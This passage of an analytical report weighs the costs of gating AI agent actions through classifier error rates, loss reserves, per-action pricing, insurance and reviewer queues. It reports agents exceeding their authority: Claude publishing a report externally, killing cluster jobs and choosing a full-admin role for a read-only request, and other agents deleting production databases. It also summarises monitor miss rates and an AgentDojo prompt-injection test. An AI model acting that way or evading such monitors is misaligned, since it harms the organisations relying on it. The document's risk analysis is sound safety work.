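The number of correct blocks falls a hundredfold, but the number of false blocks hardly changes because nearly all the actions are legitimate at every base rate. Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still lacks a clear understanding of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

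A gate can be worth having even if most of its blocks are wrong, because its value depends on prices as well as the share of blocks that are correct. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the average block loses $7 at the retailer's prices, but it would be worth about $92 if each harmful action cost $5,000.

A falling base rate also makes a simple count of blocks more misleading. Suppose the retailer's base rate drops from 2% to 0.2% while its gate still blocks half of harmful refunds and 1% of legitimate ones. It now blocks 10 harmful refunds and about 100 legitimate ones a month. The net value of the blocks falls from $14,020 to about $500, but multiplying all 110 blocks by $150 would still give $16,500.

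The share of sessions with a block doesn't show on its own whether a classifier is useful, though companies sometimes treat it as evidence. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked an action in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 legitimate actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, so Gusto could see that many blocks without a single harmful action.

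It is possible to work backwards from the block rate to the base rate:

b = (block rate − f) ÷ (c − f)

For the retailer, this gives (1.98% − 1%) ÷ (50% − 1%) = 2%, which is correct. But the method becomes unreliable when harm is rare. If auto mode blocks 0.5% of a company's actions, Anthropic's error rates imply a base rate of about 0.12%. The 0.4% false-positive rate is an estimate from about 40 blocks, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 0.5%. At 0.3%, the implied base rate doubles to 0.24%, and at 0.5% it is zero. A more direct approach is to let a few randomly chosen blocked actions run, where the possible harm is small enough.

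Finding little harm in the past is also weak evidence that the base rate is low. The UK government describes a grant scheme that reported minimal fraud and error in its first year. New checks in the second year, such as verifying claimants' identity, revealed a rate of 55%.

### Why one classifier has miss rates of 17% and 81%

The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases. About nine of them were misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Across that interval, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the share of blocks that are correct only varies between 15% and 19%. The number of harmful actions that get through varies much more, and could be anywhere from 90 to 300 out of every 1,000.

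The way Anthropic chose the cases may also have made the figure too low. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic used the same cases to tune the classifier's first stage, and classifiers usually do better on cases they were tuned on than on new ones.

Other tests of auto mode have produced very different miss rates:

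| Test | Harmful actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, run by Anthropic | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands that Anthropic used in a study of paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Ambiguous operations tasks by Ji and colleagues | 142 | 81% |

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate for real traffic, since the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The tests took place at different times in 2026, so they did not all measure the same version of the classifier.

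Ji and colleagues designed their tasks to be difficult. A user might ask the agent to clean up "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also contains other people's jobs with similar names. The 128 prompts varied in how specific the request was, how many items it could cover and how serious a mistake would be. A fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised the agent to change. The agent made or attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of these, giving the 81% miss rate (confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

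This does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, as the paper points out, because a miss rate is an average over different kinds of harmful action. For example, a gate that misses 10% of clear violations and 80% of ambiguous ones would have an overall miss rate of 17% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80%) if one harmful action in ten were ambiguous, and 80% if all of them were.

Those percentages are invented, but Anthropic's account of its classifier's misses supports the explanation. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. Ji and colleagues built their whole test around requests whose limits are unclear, where this error is most likely.

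The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks in the test. The miss rate was 53% for cancelling jobs and 93% for deleting old stored files. The file-deletion tasks account for 84 of the 142 unsafe actions, and leaving them out lowers the overall miss rate to 64%. A company would need to weight each kind of task by how often its own agents do it before using these figures.

Part of the 81% comes from actions the classifier never checks. Of the 253 actions, 93 were file edits that auto mode allows automatically, and 51 of those were unsafe. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project folder because people can review them later through version control, which records every change to the files. Ji and colleagues reply that this works less well when the files control live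 systems and the agent edits them during an automated session. For example, an edit could cancel somebody's job immediately, before anyone reviews it the next morning.

The test is limited because it used one model and simulated systems, and another model judged all the actions, although a person who checked 50 of the judgements agreed with 44. It is good evidence that auto mode handles ambiguous permissions poorly, at least as of April 2026, but it doesn't show how often ambiguous permissions arise in ordinary work.

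The share of correct blocks in a test also doesn't carry over to real use. In the test, 27 of the 49 blocks (55%) were correct, not far below the 68% in the earlier table. The share was that high because more than half of the actions in the test were unsafe. If 1 in 1,000 actions were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, only about one block in 1,000 would be correct.

### Three prevented incidents

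Organisations often justify a gate by describing a disaster it stopped. Anthropic published three such cases from its own use of auto mode. In one, Claude tried to put a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, it tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, it responded to a request for read-only access to billing by choosing a role with full administrative control.

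The cases are good evidence that a capable agent sometimes proposes seriously harmful actions during ordinary work, and that the classifier can stop them. They also give some idea of how severe the harm could be. But the avoided loss is uncertain even in these cases. The loss from ending the training jobs depends on how much progress the teams had saved and could restore. The administrative role would have caused a loss only if somebody had later misused it or the agent had made a damaging mistake with it. The public report might have done no harm if someone had removed it quickly. Anthropic gives no monetary estimate for any of them.

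The evidence on re-attempts is better. Anthropic says that in each case Claude either found a safer path or checked with the user, so it apparently did not reach the same harmful result another way.

We can't calculate the classifier's catch rate from three incidents because Anthropic does not report how many similar actions it missed. It might have stopped three out of three or three out of 300. Calculating the base rate would also require the total number of actions, and calculating the share of blocks that were correct would require the number of false blocks. Anthropic also chose which incidents to publish, and probably chose striking ones. Multiplying their average severity by the total number of blocks would therefore greatly overstate the avoided loss.

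A separate analysis by Anthropic does include a denominator. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves. This is better evidence of a difference than the three incidents, but users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work. To calculate an avoided loss from these percentages, Anthropic would also need to know what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode and how much the harm cost.

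## Rare, severe losses and the reserves held against them

The retailer can estimate the $150 loss on a harmful refund because such losses happen every month. It has no comparable record for a loss thousands of times larger that has never happened. Suppose a faulty recall notice leads the agent to refund every order from a busy weekend. The expected yearly loss from incidents like this is the number expected in a year multiplied by their average severity:

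expected yearly loss = frequency × average severity

An incident that happens once in ten years and costs $135,000 on average has an expected yearly loss of $13,500. The retailer has to estimate both the frequency and the average cost without having seen a single case. It also has to set money aside in advance as a reserve, because a year with an incident costs far more than $13,500.

### Estimating the size of a loss that has never happened

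An organisation can estimate severity by adding up what it would lose. If the weekend had 6,000 orders averaging $200, the agent would pay out $1.2 million. If the retailer recovered a quarter of that, as it does with ordinary fraud, it would lose $900,000. Investigation and customer support would add $100,000, bringing the total to $1 million.

The recovery rate is the weakest part of this estimate because it comes from individual frauds. Recovering money from thousands of customers at once may be harder. If the retailer recovered only 10%, the total would be $1.18 million.

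A limit on payouts gives a firmer figure for the possible loss than a forecast does, and it works even if nobody knows how likely the incident is. If the payment system stops refunds once they reach $100,000 in a day, and staff notice the problem that day, the same incident costs at most $175,000 at the usual recovery rate.

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method used in cybersecurity, also separates frequency from severity and breaks each into smaller parts. Analysts usually enter ranges instead of single numbers, and a simulation combines them.

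### A simulated year of losses

To simulate a year, a program draws a number of incidents from the estimated frequency, draws a severity for each incident and adds up the losses. It repeats this many times. Suppose the retailer estimates a 10% chance of one incident a year, with a severity of $50,000 in 70% of cases, $200,000 in 25% and $1 million in 5%. In 10,000 simulated years, the results would be close to these:

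| Loss in the year | Number of years |
|---|---|
| $0 | 9,000 |
| $50,000 | 700 |
| $200,000 | 250 |
| $1 million | 50 |

These invented incidents are separate from the retailer's monthly accounts. Their mean cost is $13,500 a year, or about 12 cents per allowed refund. The harmful refunds that the gate allows cost more, at $54,000 a year. But if those frauds are independent, the yearly total will usually be within $6,000 of that, so the retailer can treat it as a running cost. The rare incidents cost nothing in nine years out of ten, and a reserve equal to their mean cost would be too small in any year when one happened.

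Two tail measures describe the bad years. Value at risk at 95% is the loss that the organisation will not exceed in at least 95% of years. In the simulation, it is $50,000, the loss in the 9,500th year when the years are ranked from best to worst. Expected shortfall at 95% is the average loss in the worst 5% of years. Those 500 years include 50 with a loss of $1 million, 250 with a loss of $200,000 and 200 with a loss of $50,000, so the average is $220,000.

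Value at risk ignores how bad the losses beyond its threshold are. Suppose the worst incident would cost $10 million instead of $1 million:

| Measure | Worst incident costs $1 million | Worst incident costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mean yearly loss | $13,500 | $58,500 |
| Value at risk, 95% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Value at risk, 99% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected shortfall, 95% | $220,000 | $1,120,000 |
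| Expected shortfall, 99% | $600,000 | $5,100,000 |

Value at risk can also understate the risk when an organisation assesses its agents separately. Suppose two agents each have an independent 4% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The 95% value at risk is zero for each agent, but the chance that at least one causes a loss is 7.8%, so the value at risk for the pair is $1 million. Expected shortfall doesn't have this flaw. At the same 95% level, it is $800,000 for each agent and about $1.03 million for the pair, which is less than the $1.6 million total of the separate figures.

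*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) acknowledges this weakness but still uses value at risk in a proposed limit on the combined losses of many agents, because operators know the measure and simulating it takes little computation. Expected shortfall is a safer measure for losses as uneven as the retailer's, although it depends heavily on the cost of the worst case, which is the least certain estimate.

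### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has completed 10,000 allowed actions without a severe incident. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the true rate. If each action has a probability p of causing the incident, the chance of seeing none in n independent actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) = 3 ÷ n

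After 10,000 actions without harm, the rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a harm that costs $1 million creates an expected loss of $300 per action, compared with the $3.51 that the average allowed refund is worth to the retailer.

The $300 is an upper limit rather than a best estimate, and the true rate might be zero. A best estimate requires an assumption about the rate before the data arrived. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, the estimate after 10,000 clean actions is about 1 in 10,000, or $100 an action. Someone who already had good reasons to think the incident very unlikely would get a much lower figure.

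The retailer would need about 855,000 refunds without an incident to bring the upper limit down to $3.51, which would take more than seven years at its current volume. The simulation assumed a much lower rate of one incident in ten years, and confirming that rate from experience alone would take 30 years without an incident.

The rule also assumes that future actions resemble past ones. A new model, tool or kind of attack can suddenly break that assumption, and the earlier record is then much weaker evidence. The same caution applies to simulated tests. Mohammadi's proposed limit held in all 300 simulated runs of one test, yet the paper still reports an upper bound of 1.3% on the chance of failure. This is slightly higher than the 1% given by the rule of three because the paper uses a more conservative formula.

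### What near misses add

A near miss is an event that could have caused a severe loss but did not, because a later control or luck prevented it. Near misses are more common than the losses themselves, so an organisation can estimate their rate sooner. It then needs the chance that a near miss becomes a loss:

rate of severe loss = rate of near misses × chance that the remaining control fails

Suppose that in 10,000 refunds the agent tried 12 times to refund a large batch of orders, and the payout limit stopped it each time. The retailer then tests the limit 3,000 times, and it never fails. By the rule of three, its failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is therefore about 12/10,000 × 1/1,000 × $1 million = $1.20 per action. Even if the true rate were 20 attempts per 10,000 refunds, the figure would be only $2, which is far more useful than an upper limit of $300.

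The calculation fails if the tests are easier than real incidents, or if the same fault disables both the agent's judgement and the payout limit. It also covers only the types of incident that the retailer looks for. A rise in reported near misses may mean that staff are reporting a larger share of them, with no change in the agent.

The three harmful actions that Anthropic's classifier stopped were also near misses, but without a count of similar attempts they can't supply a rate.

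### Incidents as loss data

Some agents have already caused severe losses. In 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly lost production data when it ran destructive commands during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the system. In the PocketOS incident, reported in 2026, an agent destroyed a company's production database in nine seconds. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites both cases as evidence that a single bad action can cause irreversible loss.

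Reports of AI agents deleting production databases prove that the frequency is above zero, but estimating it would require knowing how many agents had the power to delete one and for how long. The severity of a deletion also depends on the company's backups. A company with hourly backups might lose an hour of data, while one whose last good backup is a week old loses a week of orders and has to reconstruct them.

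Recovery time is an important part of severity. In a Rubrik survey reported by SC Media, 38% of IT and security leaders expected recovery from a cyber incident to take a day or longer, up from 18% in 2024. A third expected recovery to take even longer when agents were involved. The survey is weak evidence about actual recovery times because it measured expectations and Rubrik sells data recovery software.

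Insurers normally estimate severity from closed claims, where the final cost is known. Xu and colleagues point out that no such history exists for AI agents. They used 10,037 incidents from the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of security incidents, to check that they had covered the main types of loss. They relied on 31 public cases for the dollar size of losses.

Xu and colleagues then wrote fixed rules to convert a record of an agent's actions into an expected loss, based on the customer, the task and the assets at risk. Experts accepted 295 of 300 results unchanged, which the researchers say supports the labels but doesn't confirm the size of the losses. Public cases are probably also more dramatic than typical ones, since small losses rarely make the news.

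### Pricing each action before it runs

A yearly reserve doesn't tell a gate which actions to stop. Hao-Hsuan Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes drawing on a reserve one action at a time. Chen, who works on risk management and insurance at National Chengchi University, compares each proposed action with a safe default, a less risky substitute fixed in advance:

toll = risk of loss if the action runs − risk of loss if the safe default runs

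For example, the safe default for sending an email might be saving it as a draft. The toll is only the extra loss from running the action instead of the default. It is the same kind of difference as an avoided loss, but it is calculated before the gate's decision.

Suppose the refund agent proposes a $2,000 refund that has a 10% chance of being harmful. A harmful refund of that size costs $1,500 after recovery, so the expected loss from issuing it without approval is $150. The safe default is to prepare the refund for a person's approval. A reviewer who catches 80% of harmful refunds leaves an expected loss of $30, and the escalation costs $5, for a total of $35. The toll, which is the extra expected cost of issuing the refund without approval, is $150 − $35 = $115.

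The gate can only estimate the toll, so it adds a margin for error and calls the result the action's reserve. The action runs only if its reserve fits within the remaining budget, which then falls by that amount. If we ignore the margin, a $500 budget would cover four of these refunds and leave $40. The fifth would go to a person even if the first four customers were honest, because unneeded reserves aren't returned to the budget.

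*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) gives the mathematics. The contract fixes the safe default beforehand so the operator can't choose one that makes the toll look small. If an action is less risky than its default, the toll is zero and the budget does not grow.

The retailer's example used expected losses, but Chen's main risk measure gives extra weight to large ones. For a loss L, it is:

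risk = (1 ÷ γ) × log of the average of exp(γ × L)

A higher γ gives more weight to large losses. With γ = 0.005, a 1% chance of losing $1,000 has a risk of about $181, although the expected loss is $10. Chen chose this measure partly because it is consistent over time: if one option will look at least as risky as another in every situation that could arise tomorrow, it also looks at least as risky today. Expected shortfall, recalculated at each step, does not always have this property.

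The toll still depends on choices that the mathematics doesn't determine, including the safe default, the risk measure and the assumption about what the agent will do next. Chen accepts that there are other reasonable ways to divide the risk. Two companies could therefore calculate different tolls for the same refund without either making an error.

### Seven classes of action

To apply the same rules to different agents, Chen sorts their actions into seven classes. The class determines the safe default.

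| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | View an order | The action runs |
| Adding data | Save an internal note | The action runs |
| Small payment | Give store credit below a cap | The action runs |
| Changing data | Update an address | Record the change without making it |
| Destroying data | Permanently delete an account | Log the proposed deletion |
| Large payment | Issue a refund above the cap | Draft it for a person's approval |
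| External commitment | Email a customer | Pass it to a person |

If an action fits several classes, commitment to an outsider takes priority, then payment. The program classifies each action from the tool's technical specification, so the agent can't get a cheaper class by rewording its request. The cap on small payments stays fixed as the budget grows. Related small actions must be priced together on their combined exposure, because their separate reserves could fall far short of the total loss.

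In the first three classes, the safe default is the action itself, so the toll is zero. That keeps routine work moving but leaves some losses uncounted. If the retailer set its cap at $200, a fraudulent $200 refund would cost it $150 without using any of the budget. Even when the contract adds up related payments, unrelated fraudsters could each stay within the cap. The 30 harmful refunds that the retailer misses each month could cost $4,500 without any loss appearing in the reserve. The retailer would need to budget for these separately.

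### The coverage guarantee

Chen's guarantee is that the total added loss, compared with the safe defaults, will probably never exceed the total reserves charged. It requires two conditions:

1. For each action s that the gate allows, the chance that the added loss exceeds its reserve is at most αₛ, given everything that has happened so far.
2. These chances add up to no more than α over the whole period.

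The chance that at least one reserve is too small is at most the sum of the chances that each one is. So, with probability at least 1 − α, every reserve is large enough and the running total of losses stays below the running total of reserves.

The proof is simple and doesn't require the actions to be independent, but the first condition is hard to meet. If α is 5% and the gate allows 100 priced actions, dividing the risk equally means each reserve can have at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of being too small. By the rule of three, confirming that rate from experience would take about 6,000 similar actions without a failure, and an organisation is least likely to have that many examples of its most dangerous actions.

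Chen estimates the margin for error with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set limits on future ones. The standard version assumes that past and future cases are interchangeable. An agent that changes its behaviour in response to the gate generally breaks that assumption, and Chen says such cases need a different version. Chen also leaves to later work a direct check of the first condition on data not used for calibration. The guarantee therefore holds if the reserves are accurate, but nobody has yet shown that they are in practice.

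Even then, the guarantee would not show that the gate improves outcomes, because the gate can keep losses within the budget by refusing a great deal of useful work.

### Results in four settings

Chen measured how much of the agents' authority the gate released at different budgets. Authority here is a weighted share of the proposed actions, and most of the tests gave more weight to more consequential actions. The tests used a simulation of customer refunds, recorded runs of retail and airline service agents from the public benchmark τ-bench, and database tasks with three language models.

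| Setting | Budget to release half the authority | Average reserve needed to run everything | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund simulation | 289 | 520 | 0.56 |
| Retail service | 576 | 400 | 1.44 |
| Airline service | 1,014 | 1,032 | 0.98 |
| Database tasks | 6,457 | 9,602 | 0.67 |

The budgets differ by a factor of 22, mostly because Chen assumed losses of different sizes. Chen attributes the order of the budgets to how hard the worst actions are to reverse, which is plausible, since a deleted database table is harder to put right than a mistaken refund. But the reserves are based on the assumed severities, and deleting a table alone required a reserve of about 6,400 units. Dividing each budget by the average reserve needed to run everything reduces the spread to a factor of 2.6 and changes the order.

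The database figure is also uncertain. The paper's summary gives 6,457 as the budget needed to release half the authority, but the detailed results put it above 8,000, the highest budget tested. The detailed results also show that the gate released up to 55%, which contradicts the figure above 8,000.

The refund simulation has five cases, including a routine return, a refund flagged for fraud and a request to delete an account. Its loss model includes losses from wrongful refunds and from denied legitimate requests, the latter to represent customers who leave. Without this second kind of loss, a gate that blocked everything would have no losses and appear to be the best.

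| Gate | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Reserve budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Reserve budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Reserve budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Reserve budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

At about the same level of authority, the loss under the reserve budget was roughly half the loss under the fixed cap. This is encouraging, but five invented cases are too few to show that a real retailer would benefit similarly. Even with the charge for wrongful denial, the average loss was lowest when the gate released the least authority, so choosing a budget to minimise this loss would lead to a very restrictive gate. The retailer avoids this in its own accounts by also counting the $4 gain on each legitimate refund.

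### Live tests with three models

Chen also let three language models propose actions on a real database. In one task, a table looked unused but was still needed. In the other, the models had to clean up old rows and could delete the wrong ones by mistake. Each model attempted each task five times, making 30 runs with a low budget of 500 units.

In all 30 replications, the prevented loss equalled the loss without a gate, which was $1,350 for the table and $700 for the rows. Chen calls this preventing loss on every replication. The result follows from the design, because the loss model charges a fixed amount for a harmful action and a budget of 500 can't cover a reserve of several thousand. The test is useful evidence that the software enforces its budget, but the matching dollar figures don't show how much a real company would save.

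A larger budget removed much of the protection. At 6,500 units, it was large enough for the gate to allow the models to delete the table. Two of the models deleted it in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in two, for an average loss of $540. A reserve gate checks whether an organisation has set aside enough money for a possible loss, not whether the action is sensible, so the retailer would still need a way to recognise a harmful refund that it could afford.

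After the first denial in the low-budget runs, the models made an average of 1.0 to 2.4 further proposals that required a reserve. The model that made the most on the table task made the fewest on the row task, and five runs for each combination are too few to rank the models. Some of the further proposals may have been retries, which would inflate a count of denials.

Failed requests cause a similar problem. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) reports that one model, Kimi-K2.5, produced invalid requests about 36% of the time in a refund test. An invalid request can't pay a swindler, so an unreliable agent would look safe in a simple report, even though an honest customer would still be waiting for a refund. Chen proposes sending such failures to a person and charging a fee at least as large as the average toll the agent avoided.

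All three papers are by the same author, build on each other, and assume the severity of losses. The proposal is most useful as a precise way to connect an action's price to an organisation's reserve. A company would need independent tests using its own losses before relying on the proposal.

### Losses that happen together

Separate budgets can fail to limit total losses when many agents respond to the same event. Mohammadi simulated 50 purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that could tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. When a supplier's prices rose sharply, buying immediately looked sensible to every agent, and each order passed its own check. Together, the orders exposed the company to an average of 2.4 times its limit. With 1,000 agents, the exposure was 48 times the same limit.

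A shared budget kept the total within the limit in every run. Each order used budget equal to 52% of its value, the 95th percentile of the loss after recovery, although the average loss was only 25%. But the gate allowed only 14% of the orders during the price rise, and after the budget ran out, ordinary purchases also had to wait until the next period.

The budget worked only when the charges were right. When Mohammadi halved them, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs, and the budget gave no warning. Charging four times too much was safer but allowed only 5% of the proposed spending. In another test, the price rise also made orders harder to cancel, and the average recovery fell from 75% to 25%. The company then exceeded its limit in 59% of runs while its records still showed it was safe.

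Some evidence from outside the simulation suggests that agents fail together. Mohammadi analysed recorded tests from AgentDojo, in which researchers planted malicious instructions in data that agents would read. On average, agents took the same external action in 84% of the runs where they met the same instruction, even though their tasks differed. A retailer with several agents should therefore be wary of multiplying their separate failure probabilities, particularly if the agents use the same model or read the same messages.

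### Insurance for agents

A company can insure against part of a severe loss. Xu and colleagues argue that existing cyber and software policies mainly cover breaches, outages and professional errors, and are poorly suited to damage that an agent causes while carrying out its task. Companies that supply agents often exclude liability for such losses in their contracts, which leaves the customer to pay.

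*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for handling payments involving AI agents. When a customer risks only the agent's fee, a third party holds the fee in escrow until somebody has checked the work. If the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result, as in a currency exchange, the customer can also buy insurance. The insurer may require the agent's provider to put up collateral, which the provider loses if a covered failure occurs. A customer who declines the insurance must explicitly accept the full risk.

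Their example premium is:

premium = estimated chance of failure × amount not covered by collateral × (1 + loading)

The loading pays for the insurer's costs, capital and profit. Suppose an agent handles $1,000, collateral covers $400 and the true chance of failure is 2%. The insurer's expected loss is $12. But if the insurer's assessment misses 10% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of safe transactions, the formula estimates the chance of failure at 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%. False alarms account for most of that estimate because failures are rare, just as they account for most blocks when the base rate is low. With a 20% loading, the premium is about $48. Hua and colleagues did not calibrate their simulation to real failure rates, so a company can use it to test the payment rules but not to estimate what insurance should cost.

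A premium based mainly on the average loss may also leave the insurer short in a bad year. Xu and colleagues add a charge for the tail:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × expected shortfall

Here θ is the ordinary loading and λ is the price of holding money against the worst losses. With θ at 20% and λ at 0.3, the yearly premium for the retailer's rare incidents would be 1.2 × $13,500 + 0.3 × $220,000 = $82,200, about six times the expected loss. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, adding the tail charge at λ = 0.3 raised the share of cases in which premiums covered claims and administrative costs from 1.7% to 23.8%. At λ = 1, the share rose from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought insurance.

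In tests on simulated losses, pricing each task from the agent's recorded actions, instead of charging one price for the whole product, reduced the average error from $17,700 to $569. The rules that generated the losses used the same actions and customer details as the price, so a large improvement was to be expected, and real claims would be a harder test.

Accurate prices did not reduce the losses. In 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents, a gate that intervened before risky actions cut expected shortfall by 72%, though this figure also depends on assumed severities. An insurer might therefore require such a gate as a condition of cover. Xu and colleagues think insurance is feasible only for agents with a defined role and limited permissions, because a general-purpose agent doesn't produce comparable records. The retailer's refund agent would qualify more easily than an assistant with access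 to all of the retailer's systems.

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent, because then premiums from many customers can pay for the few who have an incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes an insurance market for agents, lists correlated failures among large populations of agents as a separate kind of risk. A faulty update to a widely used model could lead thousands of customers to file claims in the same week.

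Xu and colleagues show that adding more customers can't remove this risk. Suppose such an update has a 1% chance of occurring in a given year and would raise the average claim from $13,500 to $200,000. The standard deviation of the average claim per customer would be at least √(0.01 × 0.99) × $186,500, or about $18,600, however many customers the insurer has. That is more than the expected claim in an ordinary year. The insurer would have to cap its payments, exclude these events, buy its own insurance or rely on a public guarantee.

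## The cost of escalating to a person

When a gate escalates an action, the organisation pays for a person's judgement whether or not it changes the result. In the retailer's example, each escalation costs $5 in labour and delay. A real organisation has to work out its own figure, which can have five parts: the reviewer's time, the wait for a decision, other work held up by the wait, the interruption to the reviewer's own work, and value that expires before the decision comes.

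### Measuring the five parts

Most of these costs can be calculated from a log that records when the gate escalated each action and when a reviewer opened it, decided, and returned to other work.

| Part of the cost | Formula |
|---|---|
| Reviewer time | (time of decision − time of opening) × reviewer's hourly pay |
| Wait | (time of decision − time of escalation) × cost of an hour's delay to this action |
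| Work held up | hours of delay to other work × cost of an hour's delay to that work |
| Interruption | (time of return to other work − time of decision) × reviewer's hourly pay |
| Expired value | share of escalations that expire × average value lost when one does |

The log records the hours of delay but not the cost of each hour. To estimate that cost, the retailer could compare how often customers complain or cancel after short and long waits, provided the cases are otherwise similar.

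Held-up work includes later steps that the agent can't start without the decision. The engineer at Nuro who left an agent running until 5 a.m. would have lost the whole night's work if the agent had stopped for approval at 10:05 p.m. An agent that can switch to another task while it waits loses much less work. Held-up work also includes the other cases in the reviewer's queue, and delaying them can outweigh everything else combined.

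Interruption is the hardest part to measure, because the log also has to cover the reviewer's other work. An escalation usually interrupts other work for a programmer who approves an agent's commands, but not for someone who only reviews cases. The nearest published figure is the 25% difference in Anthropic's comparison of pull requests, but it doesn't isolate the effect of interruptions.

Interruptions are easier to count than to price. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can reach. The cost may fall by less than 84%, since the remaining prompts may be the ones that take longest, so total time is a better basis for a price. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*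 (2026) describes an experiment that records both the number of prompts and the total time people spend intervening, and compares approval of each action with standing rules and automated review.

### A queue with one reviewer

Suppose one reviewer can clear 20 cases an hour, so an average review takes three minutes. Cases arrive at random, review times also vary at random, and the reviewer takes the cases in order. The standard result for such a queue is:

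mean time from arrival to decision = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of cases the reviewer can clear in an hour, and λ is the number that arrive in an hour. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents as they run, extends this to escalations using the version of the formula that covers any number of reviewers.

| Cases an hour | Reviewer busy | Mean time to decision | Total delay added by one more case | Part of that delay borne by other cases |
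|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 20 hours | 19 hours |

At 18 cases an hour, the reviewer has spare capacity for only two more, so the backlog from a busy spell takes a long time to clear. An average of nine cases are waiting or under review at any moment, which means that customers together spend nine hours waiting in every hour. In general, this total is λ ÷ (μ − λ). The delay that one more case adds is the rate at which the total rises as λ increases:

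added delay = μ ÷ (μ − λ)² = 20 ÷ 2² = 5 hours

Of these five hours, half an hour is the extra case's own time. The other four and a half hours are added waiting time for later cases, because the reviewer is further behind when they arrive.

If 20 or more cases arrive each hour, the queue grows indefinitely. Wang and Rachev (2026) prove a related result in *Operating Imperfect AI*: if a safety limit requires an organisation to escalate more cases than its reviewers can clear on average, it must either break the limit or let the backlog grow indefinitely.

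Waits can also get longer when the number of cases stays the same. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a formula that separates the causes:

mean wait before review = [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) ÷ 2] × mean review time

ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). In the table, c² is 1, so at 18 cases an hour the wait is 9 × 1 × 3 = 27 minutes, and the review itself adds three. If every review took exactly three minutes, c² would be zero and the total would fall to 16.5 minutes. If a few very long cases raised c² to 4, the total would be 70.5 minutes, even though the average review still took three.

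A small rise in the average review time also delays decisions a lot when the queue is busy. In ITPro's *The hidden cost of AI is now governance*, David Menninger of the research firm ISG notes that people typically review only the most complex cases, which take more time. If the average review took 3.2 minutes instead of three, the reviewer could clear only 18.75 cases an hour. At 18 arrivals an hour, the mean time to decision would rise from 30 minutes to 80.

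### The price of one more case

The retailer's 462 escalations a month are less than one an hour, so suppose its reviewer also handles cases from the company's other agents. The reviewer earns $40 an hour, which makes a three-minute review cost $2. Each hour that a case waits costs the retailer 60 cents in follow-up calls and lost goodwill. At 18 cases an hour, the price of one more escalation is:

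$2 + 5 × $0.60 = $5

The cost of an escalation depends on how many others there are. The same escalation costs $2.12 at 10 cases an hour and $14 at 19.

An ordinary cost report would not show that the cost of adding one more case rises almost sevenfold as the load grows from 10 cases an hour to 19. If the reviewer does nothing else, a finance team might divide the reviewer's wage by the number of cases, and that average would fall from $4.00 to $2.11 per case.

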